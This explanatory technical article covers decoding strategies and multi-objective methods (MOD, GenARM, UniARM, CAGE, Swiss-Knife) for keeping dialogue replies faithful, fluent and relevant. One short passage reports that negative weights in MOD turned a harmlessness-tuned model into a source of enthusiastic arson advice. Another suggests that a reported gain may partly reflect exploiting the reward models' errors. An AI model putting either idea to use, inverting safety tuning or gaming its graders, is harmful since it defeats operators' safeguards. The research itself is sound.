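# Constrained decoding with several criteria, and its use for faithful dialogue

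## Decoding, faithfulness and the other criteria a reply must meet

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Constrained decoding methods steer the text by ruling out some tokens or changing their probabilities during decoding, without changing the trained model.

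Researchers usually apply constrained decoding to dialogue because a fluent reply can contain claims the system had no grounds for, called hallucinations. For example, a booking assistant might name a hotel that is not in its database, or a museum's assistant might give a visitor the wrong opening time. Replies must also meet other criteria, because a reply without hallucinations can still be ungrammatical, fail to answer the question, or break a rule set by the company that runs the system.

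### From probabilities to a reply

Suppose a visitor asks a museum's assistant when the museum opens on Sunday. The system gives the model the question together with a notice from the museum's files: Sunday hours are 10 to 5, visitors under 18 enter free, and the staff entrance on Mill Street opens at 8. The notice is the source, the material on which the reply is supposed to rest. If $x$ stands for the question and the source, and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

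$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the reply so far is "The museum opens at". In this invented example, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "10" as the next token, 0.15 to "9", 0.10 to "noon", 0.08 to "11" and 0.04 to "half". It spreads the remaining 0.03 over tens of thousands of other tokens.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, here "10", so the same input always yields the same reply. But the most probable first token need not lead to the most probable sentence. Suppose "On" has a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "The" has 0.35. Greedy decoding takes "On". If the most likely next token, "Sunday", has a probability of 0.50, "On Sunday" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. But if "museum" follows "The" with a probability of 0.90, "The museum" has a probability of 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. Beam search guards against missing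 the better sentence by keeping $B$ partial replies at each step. It extends each one, scores the results by the sum of their log-probabilities and keeps the best $B$. With $B = 2$, "The museum" ranks above "On Sunday" after the second token.

Highly probable text can still be poor. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran beam search on GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, and got a passage that repeated the name of one Mexican university to the end. They traced such loops to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next. The problem is worst in open-ended writing and milder in tasks such as translation, where the input fixes most of the output; they place goal-oriented dialogue in between. Beam search also multiplies the computation by $B$, and its candidates are often nearly identical,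 as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational systems, although many older dialogue experiments used it.

The alternative is to draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the museum example, four draws in ten from the full distribution would miss "10". Absurd continuations in the tail of the distribution also remain possible. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the softmax function, which converts a model's raw scores into probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If the tail had a total probability of 0.03 at every step, a twenty-token reply would contain at least one tail token 46% of the time.

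Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains to sum to one. With $k = 3$, the museum's candidates are "10" at 0.71, "9" at 0.18 and "noon" at 0.12. A fixed $k$ doesn't suit every position in the reply. Setting $k = 3$ discards most of the dozens of words that could reasonably open it, while $k = 20$ would let in many wrong tokens when choosing the opening time, since only one is right. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, that set has four tokens for the opening time, because the first three add up to only 0.85 before rescaling, and it would have many more at the start of the reply.

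Sampling can also use a temperature $T$, which divides the model's raw scores before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so they sum to 1. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "10" rises from 0.60 to about 0.90. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

None of this prevents a reply from giving the visitor the wrong opening time. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 still fails to pick "10" in more than a third of draws, because truncation removes only implausible tokens, and "9" is a plausible hour for a museum to open.

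### Four criteria

The reply to the visitor has to meet at least four criteria, and it can fail any one of them while meeting the other three. Faithfulness, which some papers call groundedness, means that the source, read together with the conversation, supports everything the reply states. Fluency means that the reply is grammatical and natural. Relevance means that it answers what the user asked. Policy compliance means that it follows the operator's or developer's rules about what the system may say or do. For example, the museum might have told its assistant not to discuss staff access with visitors.

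| Reply to "When does the museum open on Sunday?" | Fails on |
|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 on Sunday. | nothing |
| The museum opens at 9 on Sunday. | faithfulness |
| Sunday the museum at 10 it opening. | fluency |
| Visitors under 18 get in free. | relevance |
| The museum opens at 10 on Sunday, but the staff entrance on Mill Street opens at 8. | policy compliance |

The first three criteria have close counterparts in published evaluations. For *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021), people scored replies from 1 to 5 on language proficiency, how well the reply suited the conversation, and whether the evidence fully supported it. Policy compliance has a looser counterpart in "controllability", which the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses to mean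 a text's conformity to constraints set in advance on its style, attributes or content.

*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) also defines faithfulness formally. An utterance $u$ is faithful to a body of knowledge $K$ if some non-empty part of $K$ entails it, meaning that $u$ must be true whenever that part of $K$ is true. Because that part must be non-empty, a reply such as "That's nice", which rests on no fact, does not count as faithful, and annotators put it in a separate class of generic replies. In practice, the researchers apply the definition somewhat loosely. When a user asks the system whether it surfs, their model answer is that it is only a bot and cannot, followed by a fact about surfing from the source. The source does not entail the first half of that answer, although it is plainly the right thing to say.

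Unfaithful statements come in two kinds. An intrinsic error contradicts the source or mixes up its details. For example, the notice contains both "10" and "8", and a reply that gives 8 as the opening time for the public doors misuses a number from the notice. An extrinsic error adds something the source doesn't mention, such as a café on the second floor.

### Faithful is not the same as true

The reply that mentions a café may well be true, but it is still unfaithful. Conversely, "The museum opens at 10" would be faithful but false if the museum had moved its Sunday opening to 11 and nobody had updated the notice. Li and colleagues distinguish factual consistency, which is agreement with the input, from factual correctness, which is agreement with the world. They report research on text summarisation in which more than half of the entities that models added without support were factually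 correct.

A measured rate of hallucination is therefore not a rate of error, and a strict method will remove some statements that are correct and even useful. The reason to accept this loss is that a system can compare a reply with a document it has, but has no comparable access to the facts. Rashkin and colleagues present faithfulness to trusted documents as a more limited goal than truthfulness, and they warn that the same techniques would also work for repeating an unreliable source. Whoever maintains the document becomes responsible for its accuracy.

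### Hard and soft constraints

Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling all choose tokens using a single number, the probability the model assigns to each token. That probability combines the influence of grammar, the topic, the source and whatever the model learned in training, so we can't tell from it whether a token is well supported or merely common. To apply a criterion separately, a method must add another test or score, which it can do in two ways.

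A hard constraint is a condition that no permitted output may break. At the level of tokens it defines a permitted set $A$, gives everything outside $A$ a probability of zero and rescales the rest. A soft constraint excludes nothing. It gives each token $v$ a score $s(v)$ for how well it serves the criterion and multiplies the model's probability accordingly, with $\lambda$ fixing how much the score counts:

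$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\, e^{\lambda s(v)}$$

If the bonus for agreeing with the notice doubles the weight of "10", its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and one visitor in four still gets something else. A hard rule that admits only the recorded Sunday opening time raises the probability of "10" to 1. A looser hard rule that admits any number in the notice would also allow "5", "8" and "18".

A hard constraint on faithfulness or policy needs a test that a computer can apply without error, preferably before the reply is complete. Banning the token "Mill" stops the assistant from naming Mill Street but not from mentioning "the side door". Rashkin and colleagues tested finished replies instead. Their system sampled a reply, checked it for first-person pronouns, overlap with the evidence and entailment by the evidence, and sampled again if it failed, up to ten times. With T5, a language model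 from Google, 75% of the replies on familiar topics passed the entailment check, compared with 45% under ordinary sampling. The system still returned the 25% that failed, so the check was not a hard constraint in practice.

### Two kinds of dialogue, two kinds of source

In task-oriented dialogue the user wants something done, and the source is the result of a database query or a program. In MultiWOZ, a collection of about ten thousand written conversations, one person plays a tourist in Cambridge and another plays a clerk who looks up restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. SMCalFlow covers requests about calendars, weather, places and people, and pairs each user turn with a small program whose result the reply has to report. Sources like these consist of fields and values, so it is feasible to list the claims a reply may contain.

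In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the source is a passage of prose, and the user mostly wants to learn something. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a "wizard" with access to Wikipedia sentences talks to a curious partner. The people who played the wizard often ignored the sentence in front of them. Rashkin and colleagues found that 44% of the training replies are in the first person, and a classifier judged only 23% to follow from the evidence. To make FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues paid workers to edit the wizard's replies in part of that collection, and the workers changed 84.7% of them across 5,649 dialogues. In their checks, 94.4% of replies in FaithDial were faithful, against 20.9% in the original. TopicalChat gives both speakers knowledge from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles, and in an earlier sample nearly half of its replies contained nothing that the source supported. MultiDoc2Dial contains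 conversations about US public services, where the answer may be spread across several documents.

These figures matter for interpreting the experiments because a model fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia or TopicalChat has learned from people who embellished. Some of the behaviour that a decoding method has to suppress was therefore learned from the training data.

### How the criteria pull apart

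A human assessment suggests that the most faithful replies are not also the most natural and apt, so a single well-chosen decoding procedure is not enough. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, music and sport that draw on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as subject, relation and object. They generated 300 replies with each of five decoding procedures, and three annotators judged every reply. The hallucinated share below combines their counts of replies with extrinsic errors, intrinsic errors or both.

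| Procedure | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic | Coherent with the dialogue | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% | 81.7% | 95.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% | 83.3% | 97.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% | 87.7% | 98.3% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% | 80.3% | 97.3% |

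Greedy decoding produced the fewest hallucinations and top-k sampling nearly twice as many. The researchers' explanation is that a model with the right facts in its input often puts most of its probability on the correct reply, and sampling makes it more likely to choose another. Greedy decoding also produced the most generic replies and the fewest grammatical ones. The first four procedures lie on a Pareto front for hallucination, coherence and grammar, meaning that switching from one to another makes at least one of the three worse. Only top-k sampling is not on the front, because nucleus sampling at 0.9 beats it on all three.

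The paper's broader claim is that more diverse replies are hallucinated more often, where "diverse" means "less often generic". The evidence for this comes from comparing sampling with greedy decoding and beam search, and the pattern does not hold within sampling. Nucleus sampling at 0.5 gave more generic replies than at 0.9 and slightly more hallucinated ones, though the difference in hallucination is small compared with the study's margins of error. Hallucination is also common in the training data, where 54.8% of OpenDialKG's own replies mention entities that neither the dialogue nor the neighbouring facts in the graph support.

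Relevance can also fall when faithfulness improves. Rashkin and colleagues trained T5 with extra input tokens that marked how closely each training reply followed its evidence, then used the tokens for the closest match when generating replies. Average faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5, while relevance fell from 4.84 to 4.66 and fluency stayed at 5.00. Their example from GPT-2, using the same method, shows how a reply can lose relevance. A user says she has no sense of balance and finds even a bicycle hard, and the model replies by copying the source sentence, which is about unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking. Annotators found the same problem in human replies in an earlier sample of Wizard of Wikipedia, where 8.5% were faithful but uncooperative.

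The conflict over decoding is weaker in newer models. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on FaithDial, using a judge model to estimate the share of faithful replies. For Llama2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, greedy decoding reached 86.9% and top-k 75.3%, while top-k scored higher on variety of wording. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the gap shrank with model size, from 5.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 2.5 at 7 billion and 0.3 at 14 billion, where the two procedures scored 91.9% and 91.6%. Larger models presumably assign less probability to unsupported tokens, so the choice of procedure matters less.

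A higher temperature can be safer than temperature zero, the most cautious setting. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, at four temperatures on questions about supplied documents. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases. But most models fabricated less at higher temperatures when asked about things absent from the documents, and endless loops were up to 48 times as frequent at zero as at 1.0. The study tested question answering, not conversation, and Roig works for Kamiwaza, an AI vendor. Temperature changed overall accuracy by only 1.3 to 3.6 points in the six models for which Roig lists the spread, while the best and worst models differed by 72 points.

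## Combining criteria by weights, and what weights cannot reach

A system that scores replies on several criteria still has to choose one reply. The simplest way is to combine the scores into a weighted sum. If $s_i(y)$ is the score of reply $y$ on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that criterion, the system picks the reply with the highest value of

$$S_w(y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

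An operator who cares more about faithfulness raises its weight. As long as every weight is positive, the reply with the highest weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, the set of replies for which no alternative does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. For any reply off the front, some alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so that alternative has a higher sum. But some replies on the front don't have the highest sum under any choice of weights.

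### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a system has three candidate replies.

| Reply | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.95 |

A reads well but is mostly invented, C is accurate but barely readable, and B is passable on both counts. All three are on the Pareto front, since B is more faithful than A and more fluent than C. With weight $w$ on fluency and $1-w$ on faithfulness, the sums are $0.20 + 0.75w$ for A, $0.55$ for B and $0.95 - 0.75w$ for C. A scores higher than B whenever $w$ is above 0.467, and C scores higher than B whenever $w$ is below 0.533. Together these ranges cover every weight, so B never has the highest sum. At $w = 0.5$, A and C tie at 0.575.

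On a plot of fluency against faithfulness, the two scores add up to 1.15 everywhere on the straight line from A to C. B's scores add up to 1.10, so B lies below the line. Raising B to 0.60 on both criteria would lift it above the line, but it would still win only for weights between 0.467 and 0.533. By contrast, requiring a minimum score of 0.5 on each criterion would select the original B.

If the operator cares only about average scores, the loss of B doesn't matter, because tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of 0.575 on both criteria, which is better than B on both. But each visitor to the museum gets only one reply, and half of them would get the one that is mostly invented.

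### Scores on different scales

The weights in this example match each criterion's relative influence because both scores run from 0 to 1 and are equally spread out. Scores from reward models, which are trained to score a text on one criterion, need not share a range or spread. These models usually learn from people's preferences between pairs of replies, which leaves the scale of their scores arbitrary. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a criterion's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores among the candidates. If the standard deviation of faithfulness scores is four times that of fluency scores, equal weights give faithfulness four times as much influence.

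To fix this, they normalise each criterion's scores by subtracting the current candidates' average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that each criterion's influence equals its weight. They also prove that weights can select any candidate on the convex hull of the front, here A and C, and that normalising the scores doesn't enlarge this set, so B still can't be selected.

Normalising also discards the absolute level of the scores. If every candidate is almost equally faithful, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. If every candidate is unfaithful, the least bad one still gets a high normalised score.

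### Mixing models tuned for different criteria

A weighted sum can also be built into a model's next-token probabilities, so the system doesn't have to generate and score a set of finished replies. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called multi-objective decoding (MOD), which starts from several copies of one reference model, each fine-tuned for a single criterion.

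Let $R_i(y)$ be the reward for criterion $i$. Fine-tuning commonly looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R_i(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the replies that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The best model has a closed form, in which $Z_i$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

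$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

This follows from substituting the expression into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z_i - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi_i$.

By the same argument, the best model for the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i R_i(y)/\beta}$. The closed form also shows that $e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi_i(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the tuned models can stand in for the rewards:

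$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. The optimum for any weighting is therefore the product of the tuned models, each raised to the power of its weight. An operator can change the weights without training anything or using a reward model.

Multiplying the models' probabilities favours replies that are plausible under every model. With two models weighted 0.5 each, a reply with a probability of 0.20 under both scores 0.20, while one with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.01 scores about 0.06, although the two replies have the same average probability.

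The penalty can also make B the most probable reply. With equal weights, the rewards of A and C are each 0.025 higher than B's. If $\beta = 0.1$, B becomes the most probable once the reference model gives it at least 1.28 times the probability of each of the others. At $\beta = 0.01$, the required ratio is 12.2. The reference model's probabilities thus act as another criterion, which has little influence when the penalty is weak.

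Shi and colleagues show that the method fails without any penalty, using an example with four replies and two rewards. The first reply scores 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1, the third 0 on both, and the fourth ½ on both. The fourth is the best under equal weights. But each tuned model puts all its probability on the reply that scores highest on its own reward, so both models give zero probability to the third and fourth replies, and no way of combining the models can show which of those two is the good compromise.

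### From whole replies to single tokens

The derivation concerns whole replies. Shi and colleagues prove that if the tuned models are exactly optimal, the reply with the highest product is the most probable one under the reference model among all replies whose weighted reward is at least as high. Any reply that was more probable under the reference model, with at least as much weighted reward, would have a higher product. The guarantee covers only the weighted total, so a high fluency reward can still make up for a low faithfulness reward.

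Finding that reply would mean comparing every possible reply. MOD instead goes token by token, choosing the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \pi_i(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

This is greedy decoding on the combined probabilities, so it can miss a better sentence. Combining models adds another problem, because the next-token probabilities don't show whether the models will agree on later tokens.

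Suppose two equally weighted models each give a probability of 0.5 to opening a reply with "The museum" and 0.5 to opening it with "On Sunday". After "The museum", one model gives 0.99 to a cheerful ending and 0.01 to an accurate one, and the other model does the reverse. After "On Sunday", both give 0.99 to the accurate ending. Applied to whole replies, the product rule gives "On Sunday" a probability of 0.83, because the models agree on what follows it, but applied token by token, it gives the two openings 0.5 each.

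Shi and colleagues say that the greedy shortcut reduces performance only slightly, but they list it among the method's limitations. Imperfect tuning adds to the error. Their bound on the shortfall from the optimum is proportional to the largest difference, over all replies, between a reply's log-probability under a tuned model and under the ideal one. Since a reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, an error of 0.05 per token can add up to 5 over a hundred tokens, so the bound is weak for long replies.

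### What the experiments with MOD found

The experiments mainly compared MOD with parameter merging, also known as rewarded soups, which averages the tuned models' parameters using the same weights as MOD and then runs the single merged model. Shi and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and scored the replies to 2,000 prompts with reward models. With equal weights on the three criteria, MOD averaged 0.44 and merging 0.39, the paper's headline gain of 12.8%. The table also includes the three single-criterion models, with averages calculated from their reported scores.

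| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merged parameters, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Tuned for helpfulness only | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness only | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Tuned for humour only | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

The headline percentage gain means little, because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would shrink the gain to under 4% without changing any comparison between replies. MOD had the higher weighted score at seven of the ten mixed weightings. The merged model scored higher at the other three, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. At all ten, the merged model was more helpful, while MOD was more harmless and more humorous.

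More surprisingly, the models tuned only for humour or only for harmlessness have higher average scores than the equal-weight mixture. This is consistent with the theory, which maximises reward minus the penalty, because a single-criterion model can get more reward by moving further from the reference model. Imperfect tuning and the token-level shortcut may also contribute. An operator who wants the highest average score should test the single-criterion models before assuming that a mixture will score higher.

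Retraining for a chosen combination was sometimes better than MOD. It balanced harmlessness with humour better, and a retraining method was slightly better in a test of helpfulness against harmlessness on Alpaca-7B. But retraining has to be repeated for every new set of weights.

MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and it also scored better than that model on reasoning and toxicity. With roughly equal weights, the mixture solved 22.0% of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.

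The weights must sum to one, but they can be negative. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the mixture gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone who controls the weights can therefore use a model tuned for harmlessness to produce harmful text.

### Steering one frozen model

MOD needs a separately tuned copy of the main model for each criterion. A method that needs less compute keeps one large model unchanged and uses smaller reward models to adjust its next-token probabilities. An ordinary reward model scores a finished reply, which gives little guidance about the next token. An autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the reply's tokens. Training on pairs of replies raises this sum for the preferred reply relative to the other. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, the model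 can score each candidate token before the reply is finished.

In *GenARM*, a method from 2025, each criterion has its own reward model $\pi_{\theta_i}$ with weight $\alpha_i$, and the next token follows

$$\tilde\pi(v) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(v) \prod_i \pi_{\theta_i}(v)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

This is a soft constraint whose score is the log-probability under the reward model. In the museum example, the main model gives "10" odds of 4 to 1 over "9". Suppose a faithfulness reward model gives "10" a probability of 0.80 and "9" a probability of 0.05, a ratio of 16. With a weight of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, the ratio contributes a factor of $16^{0.5} = 4$, and the odds in favour of "10" become 16 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 5 and the odds exceed four million to one, so a formally soft constraint can behave almost like a hard one.

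Running a separate reward model for each criterion is slow, and independently trained models can conflict. PARM, also from 2025, trains a single reward model and mixes some of its parameters according to the weights. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps one set of internal features for all criteria and uses the weights to scale and shift them. The feature vector $h$ becomes $(1+\gamma) \odot h + \eta$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The model computes $\gamma$ and $\eta$ from the weights and from short descriptions of the criteria.

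A small change in weight should cause only a small change in the reply. Xie and colleagues show PARM falling short of this on one offensive prompt. When the weight on helpfulness dropped from 1.0 to 0.9, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68. UniARM gave the same reply at both weights and then moved more gradually towards harmlessness.

### Measuring a whole set of trade-offs

To compare methods that offer many trade-offs, researchers run each method at several weightings and plot the average scores. They often summarise the plot by its hypervolume. With two criteria, this is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each result; with three, it is the corresponding volume. A larger hypervolume means that the results are better, more varied or both.

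For replies A and C alone, with the reference point at zero on both criteria, the hypervolume is 0.34. Adding B raises it by 36%, to 0.4625, even though no weighted sum would select B. The percentage depends on the reference point, though. With the reference point at −1 on both criteria, B still adds an area of 0.1225, but the increase is less than 4%.

Xie and colleagues used 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness to guide Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023. UniARM's hypervolume was 129.2, against 109.0 for PARM, 97.7 for GenARM, 88.7 for MOD and 68.5 for parameter merging. The weighted score, averaged over all the weightings, was 3.58 with UniARM and 2.75 with PARM. The small reward models could also guide the larger Alpaca-65B, where UniARM reached 131.8 and PARM 120.9. In a third test, with humour added as a criterion and a 13-billion-parameter model generating the text, UniARM's gain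 over PARM was 5.4%.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the reverse order for the older methods in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, using the same two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, with Alpaca-7B and prompts from the same dataset. Their hypervolumes are 114.1 for MOD, 110.7 for GenARM and 102.6 for PARM. The prompts and weightings were not identical, and PARM's averaged weighted scores are about a fifth of those in the UniARM paper, which suggests different scaling. Whatever the reason, the ranking changed between two such similar tests, so it is poor grounds for preferring one of these methods to another.

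### Alternatives to fixed weights

Chen and colleagues' method, CAGE, treats the criteria as players in a game. It borrows from the economics of common agency, where several parties each pay one agent to act in their interest. Here the agent is the language model, and the payments are bonuses on the 50 most probable next tokens.

If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and gives a token the reward $q_j$, its bonus $b_j$ for that token can be anything from zero to $w_j q_j$. The model multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the token's total bonus and $\tau$ controls how strongly the model responds. Each criterion's payoff is the expected value of $w_j q_j - b_j$, so raising its bonus for a token makes the model more likely to choose that token but reduces the payoff if it does. An algorithm adjusts one criterion's bonuses at a time, holding the others fixed, until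 no criterion can increase its payoff by changing its own bonuses. It repeats this for every token of the reply.

The user still has to set the weights, which now cap each criterion's influence instead of fixing it. Chen and colleagues prove that the outcome still maximises the weighted reward, minus one penalty for moving away from the original model and another for suppressing any token too far. Among candidates that are equally likely under the original model, one with a higher weighted sum therefore never gets a lower probability, and a compromise such as B still cannot become more likely than both A and C.

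CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261.3 on the helpfulness and harmlessness test. The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 200%, but by its figures the gain is 129% over MOD, the best of the other methods. In this test, the reward models that guided the decoding also graded the results, so part of the gain may come from exploiting their errors. With humour as a third criterion and Llama 2 7B generating the text, CAGE's hypervolume was only slightly higher than GenARM's, at 7.26 compared with 7.17.

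*Swiss-Knife* changes how the system compares candidates. A smaller model proposes seven versions of the next step in a reply, and scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness rate each one and attach an estimate of uncertainty. The system combines each candidate's normalised scores into a weighted sum and then compares the candidates in pairs. Candidate $a$ gets the rating

$$r_a = \sum_{b \ne a} g(\Delta_{ab} / s_{ab})$$

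Here $\Delta_{ab}$ is $a$'s weighted sum minus $b$'s, and $g$ is an increasing function. The divisor $s_{ab}$ grows with the uncertainty of the two scores, so a difference between uncertain scores counts for less. If all candidates' scores are equally uncertain, the ranking is the same as under the weighted sum, and B still loses. B can come first if A's score is very uncertain, but this reflects doubt about A's score, not a preference for balance.

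The system then samples a candidate, favoring those with higher ratings. Karmakar and colleagues prove that a small error in the scores changes the probabilities only slightly, whereas if the system always took the top candidate, a small error could reverse the choice between two that are nearly tied. Sampling from the plain weighted sums would also limit the effect of small errors. Karmakar and colleagues report a combined score of 0.797 for balancing the three criteria, against 0.750 for the best of five other methods.

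*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents MAHALO, a system that moves some of the work back into training by giving one model a separate output layer for each criterion. During decoding, it takes a weighted sum of the layers' raw scores, which is equivalent to the product of probabilities in MOD but needs only one model. A separate reward model can also choose among candidates for the next step, such as a line of a calculation or a turn in a tutoring conversation.

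Across mathematics, human values and tutoring, Shen and colleagues found that this step-by-step selection helped most where a program could check the answer, while training with several objectives helped more for subjective criteria. Faithfulness could be either kind of criterion, since a program can check a hotel's price against a database, but deciding whether a paragraph supports a casual remark takes judgement.

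### Which criteria the experiments covered

Most of this evidence concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, often with humour as a third criterion. Some tests used prompts from conversations between people and assistants, but they did not score replies against a supplied source. The honesty criterion in *Swiss-Knife* is related to faithfulness, but a reply can be honest about what the model "believes" and still make claims that the supplied document does not support.

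Only the work on MOD comes close to the problem of faithful dialogue, and its two relevant experiments are outside dialogue. In one, Shi and colleagues combined two T5-Large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. MOD and parameter merging performed about equally well. The researchers then reversed the signs of two sets of attention parameters in one model. This didn't change that model's output, because the two minus signs cancel when the model multiplies the sets together. But it made the parameters a poor match for the other model's, so averaging them worked less well and merging performed worse than MOD.

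The other experiment combined two versions of Llama 2 7B, one tuned for summary quality and one for faithfulness, to summarise Reddit posts. Across 11 weightings, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than merging or retraining, as scored by the two reward models. But it made two errors in one of the paper's sample outputs, for a post whose writer has seen a housemate's boyfriend on a dating app and wonders whether to tell her. The model tuned for faithfulness summarises the post correctly, while the model tuned for quality says that the housemate is using the app. With equal weights, MOD repeats that mistake and adds a "potential gold digger" who is not in the post.

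## Setting minimum levels instead of weights

The museum may find it hard to decide how much fluency is worth in units of faithfulness, but it probably knows that a wrong opening time is unacceptable, however well the reply reads. A threshold expresses this kind of requirement. The system maximises one criterion, the primary objective, over the replies that reach a minimum score $\tau_j$ on each of the others:

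$$\max_y \; s_1(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_j(y) \ge \tau_j \;\text{ for } j = 2, \dots, k$$

Thresholds can select any reply on the Pareto front, including compromises like B that no weights can select. Setting each threshold to the desired reply's score on that criterion selects that reply. If another permitted reply had a higher primary score, it would be better on one criterion and no worse on the rest, so the desired reply wouldn't be on the front.

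The drawback is that a reply gets no credit for exceeding a threshold. If fluency is the primary objective and the minimum for faithfulness is 0.5, a reply that scores 0.91 on fluency and 0.51 on faithfulness beats one that scores 0.90 and 0.99.

When a system has a few finished replies to choose from, it can discard any that fall below a threshold and pick the best of the rest. It needs another technique to search among all possible replies.

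### What a multiplier does

The usual technique is to fold the thresholds into a single expression, the Lagrangian. It is easiest to write with losses, where lower is better. Let $f_i(y)$ be the loss of reply $y$ on criterion $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the highest loss allowed. With the model's own probability as the primary objective, the Lagrangian is

$$L(y, \lambda) = -\log P(y \mid x) + \sum_i \lambda_i \,(f_i(y) - \epsilon_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

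Each $\lambda_i$ is a multiplier that sets the penalty per unit of excess loss. If a reply breaks a constraint, its penalty can be made as large as we like by raising the multipliers. For a reply within the limits, the penalty is largest when the multipliers are zero, and it is then zero too. We can therefore solve the original problem by finding the highest value that the multipliers can produce for each reply, then choosing the reply for which that value is lowest.

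If the multipliers are fixed, however, the $\epsilon_i$ terms are constants, so the Lagrangian is again a weighted sum. One way to avoid this is to change the multipliers during the search.

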